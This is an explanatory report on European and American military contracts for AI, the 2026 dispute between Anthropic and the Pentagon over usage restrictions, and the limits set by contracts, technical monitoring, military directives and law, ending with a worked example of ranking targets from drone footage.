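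Germany went ahead with its purchase in February 2026, awarding Helsing a €268 million contract for loitering munitions, with an option for €1 billion more, and giving the Berlin company Stark a matching contract. These figures come from Robotics Press's *Helsing*, an aggregator's profile that credits the trade outlet C4ISRNET. Another profile on the same site mentions a €540 million contract, which appears to be the two companies' contracts added together.

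Even the smaller figure overstates what Germany has committed to buy. Parliament allowed series purchases only after the drones pass qualification, so firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for the tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Großwald took this from the German trade outlet hartpunkt, whose *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the HX-2 completed its live-warhead tests in November. Stark's drone had finished its own in August.

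A larger German project is for software to link fighters, drones and sensors. In June 2026, after the joint Franco-German fighter programme collapsed, Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, according to documents that Politico saw. Stan (2026) is headlined *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*, but its text describes a planned award. By November, Helsing had delivered a first version of the mission software as source code, which the German state owns, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026).

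These contracts show that Germany still trusts Helsing enough to pay for more development and testing, but not that the earlier complaints were wrong. Investors also acted before the complaints were resolved, and Helsing's valuation more than doubled in the funding round that followed the April 2025 report. Expected defence spending is therefore a more plausible explanation for investors' change of mind than Helsing's results in the field.

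### Better explanations of the turn

Russia's invasion explains the money for military work in Europe well. It explains the American developers' turn less well, since OpenAI did not change its policy until almost two years after the invasion. Meta and Google put more weight on competition with other countries in AI, and Meta named China. This reason suits the companies because it makes a commercial decision look patriotic. DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 may have influenced Google and Mistral, but it cannot explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already turned to military work in 2024.

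The cost of building models fits the timing of the main policy changes in 2024 better than American procurement does. Developers already needed new revenue by then, but the Pentagon's large awards came only afterward. Both probably contributed, because the Pentagon was a very large potential customer even before it paid much.

Palantir and Anduril had shown that an American technology company could build a large business on selling to the American military. They also gave AI developers a practical way into military work, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all worked with one or both of them. Helsing had no comparable role for any American developer. It is following Palantir with its newest product, Clarity. *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (Stenlund, 2026) describes Clarity as aimed at European governments that hesitate to buy from a company so close to the American military.

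## Who limits the military use of frontier models

Developers can limit the military use of their frontier models through contracts and by monitoring customers. Armed forces also have their own rules, and everyone involved has to obey the law. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested all of these limits.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began discussing the use of Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with an "all lawful purposes" clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous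 warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put wording equivalent to the "all lawful purposes" clause into every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each refusal. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, on practical grounds. He thought they "may prove critical" one day, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon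 had not accepted.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other because Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential. He rejected the clause on February 26.

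The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Talks with Anthropic continued, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

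Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He complained that the company wanted a role in approving military decisions, and later explained that its leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

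If Michael described the December meeting correctly, his worry was reasonable, because no commander wants to phone a supplier during an attack. His warning that Anthropic could disable Claude had much weaker support. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government later backed away from the claim.

The Pentagon then made agreements with seven other companies. Under Hegseth's January order, their contracts should contain the clause that Anthropic refused, and Google is known to have accepted it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September.

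Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, the District Court in California set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

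On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the second law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority held that good intentions are no defence. The majority reasoned that although Anthropic had no kill switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

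The difference between the two laws explains only part of the conflict. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law, but the courts also disagreed about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that Anthropic's public criticism played no part. That refusal could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, since the lack of that term gave the Pentagon no reason to care whether a contractor used Claude for its payroll.

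On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the second designation stands for now.

### Contracts

A contract can forbid uses that the law permits. The developer can end the contract if the customer breaks the terms, but it has to find out about the breach first. The customer can also refuse the terms and buy from another developer, so a contract can keep one company's model out of a military program without stopping the program.

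After the designation, insisting on terms also became far more expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation.

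OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions as the company's three "red lines". The contract language it published is looser. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its ban on the model independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

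OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published language only partly supports this. Its testing requirement cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's weapons directive, but its sentence about human control has no date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects more broadly that existing law has wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself.

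OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. Language added on March 2 prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data, the legal gap Amodei had described. The word "deliberate" may still allow the military to use data it picks up while looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

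### Technical monitoring

When customers use a model over the internet, their requests normally pass through computers run by the developer or its cloud provider, where automated classifiers can check them. The developer can also suspend an account. On an air-gapped network, requests and answers stay on the military's machines, so the developer has no way to check whether the military follows the restrictions in its contract. Google employees raised this problem in an April 2026 letter about the company's military work.

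Anthropic was in much the same position. The version of Claude it built for national security customers includes a safeguard that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The District Court therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Training is the one technical limit that still works without a connection, because a model that has learned to refuse a request will refuse it on any network. But Anthropic had trained this version to refuse less, and the Pentagon tests every new model before approving it.

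OpenAI kept more control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It does not install models on devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. That is a good argument for a drone that has to work under jamming, but a weapon can also receive its targets over a data link. A classifier would have trouble detecting this use, since a request for a list of vehicles looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a missile launcher.

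Monitoring that can block a request also gives the developer the kind of power that the Pentagon objected to. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with waivers of up to a year. Read strictly, the policy could cover OpenAI's classifiers.

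In February, the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though OpenAI kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. The Pentagon seems to have cared less about the technical risk than about whether a supplier accepted its authority.

### The military's own rules

The Pentagon can see what its personnel do with a model and can punish them for misuse. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. Under it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before development and another before fielding. Weapons that pass can go into service, and the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate.

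The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. Trump's June memorandum gave it 90 days to issue an update and requires a review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

The memorandum's safeguards require AI to be reliable and controllable, and make commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls the civil liberties language lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A closing provision supports EPIC's scepticism, because it prevents anyone from enforcing the memorandum against the government in court.

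### National and international law

Laws bind every company and agency, so a defence ministry cannot avoid them by changing suppliers. But they change slowly and often exempt the military. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin concludes that a European developer that refused a military use would have no regulator to appeal to and could rely only on its contract. The act presumably still covers the civilian uses of a model that Mistral also sells to civilians, but this does not help anyone who objects to its military use.

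A U.S. Senate committee has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Committee approval does not make the rules law.

International commitments are looser still. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*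 (2026). Even a written version would have to define "involved", which could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump said such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, takes a similar view, saying that what customers do with its models is "not our business". They have a point, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a company in San Francisco knows little about any particular operation.

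Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier, but he claimed the right not to sell for two purposes. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere, but it does not justify punishing a company that declines. The argument also applies to legislatures, yet Congress never voted on whether "lawful" was a sufficient limit because Hegseth introduced the requirement by memorandum.

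Others argue that democracies need this technology because their adversaries will use it with fewer scruples. Amodei, OpenAI and Helsing's founders all agree that democracies need it, so the argument is no reason to favor one of their positions over another. The Pentagon also acted against this argument when it gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth himself had called "exquisite".

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that lawful use is not the same as safe use. The law determines whether soldiers may attack a target but barely addresses how often a model misidentifies one. Language models produce confident errors, and a soldier under pressure may have no quick way to check them. The Pentagon tries to address this through testing, which its directive requires for autonomous systems. Testing works best for a system with a narrow job, because testers cannot anticipate everything that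 soldiers will ask of a general-purpose model.

In court, judges cited the same unreliability in the government's favor. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a reason for caution with all frontier models, including those that replaced Claude, and it is at least as strong an argument against the clause as against Anthropic.

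*Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argues more broadly that talk of an arms race leads developers and governments to accept lower safety thresholds than they would for other equipment on which lives depend. A Pentagon document quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* fits this argument unusually well: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A defender of the policy could reply that delay can also lead to deaths if an enemy fields better systems first. That may be true, but it is a reason to compare the two risks for each use rather than decide in advance which is greater, as the Pentagon did in this document.

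The developers' behaviour partly supports the argument. OpenAI says it refused to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. Anthropic gave up its military business rather than drop its last two restrictions, but it had already dropped most of the others during the negotiations.

### An example: ranking targets from drone footage

Suppose an officer gives a model an hour of drone footage and asks it to list the vehicles and rank them as targets. Before January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade this as military activity. After that date, whether the policy allowed it depended on whether ranking targets counts as using a weapon. OpenAI could have called it analysis, because the model doesn't fire anything. Lucy Suchman would presumably have replied that the ranking helps aim a weapon.

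An "all lawful purposes" contract makes that argument unnecessary, because it lets the officer use a model to rank any vehicles the officer may lawfully attack. OpenAI's additional terms would not prevent this, because the model is not directing a weapon independently. Anthropic's two restrictions would probably have allowed it too, as long as a person chose the target. Amodei described even partially autonomous weapons as vital to the defence of democracy.

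Helsing's rules also permit the ranking if the customer is a democracy. Its Clarity software does similar work, but Helsing says the software also requires independent sources to agree and an operator to approve.

An "all lawful purposes" clause provides no check against a model mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier, so catching the error depends entirely on the military's own procedures. With Clarity, a second source might contradict the first, or the operator might notice the mistake. The operator is much less likely to notice it with forty vehicles on the list and a few seconds to check each.
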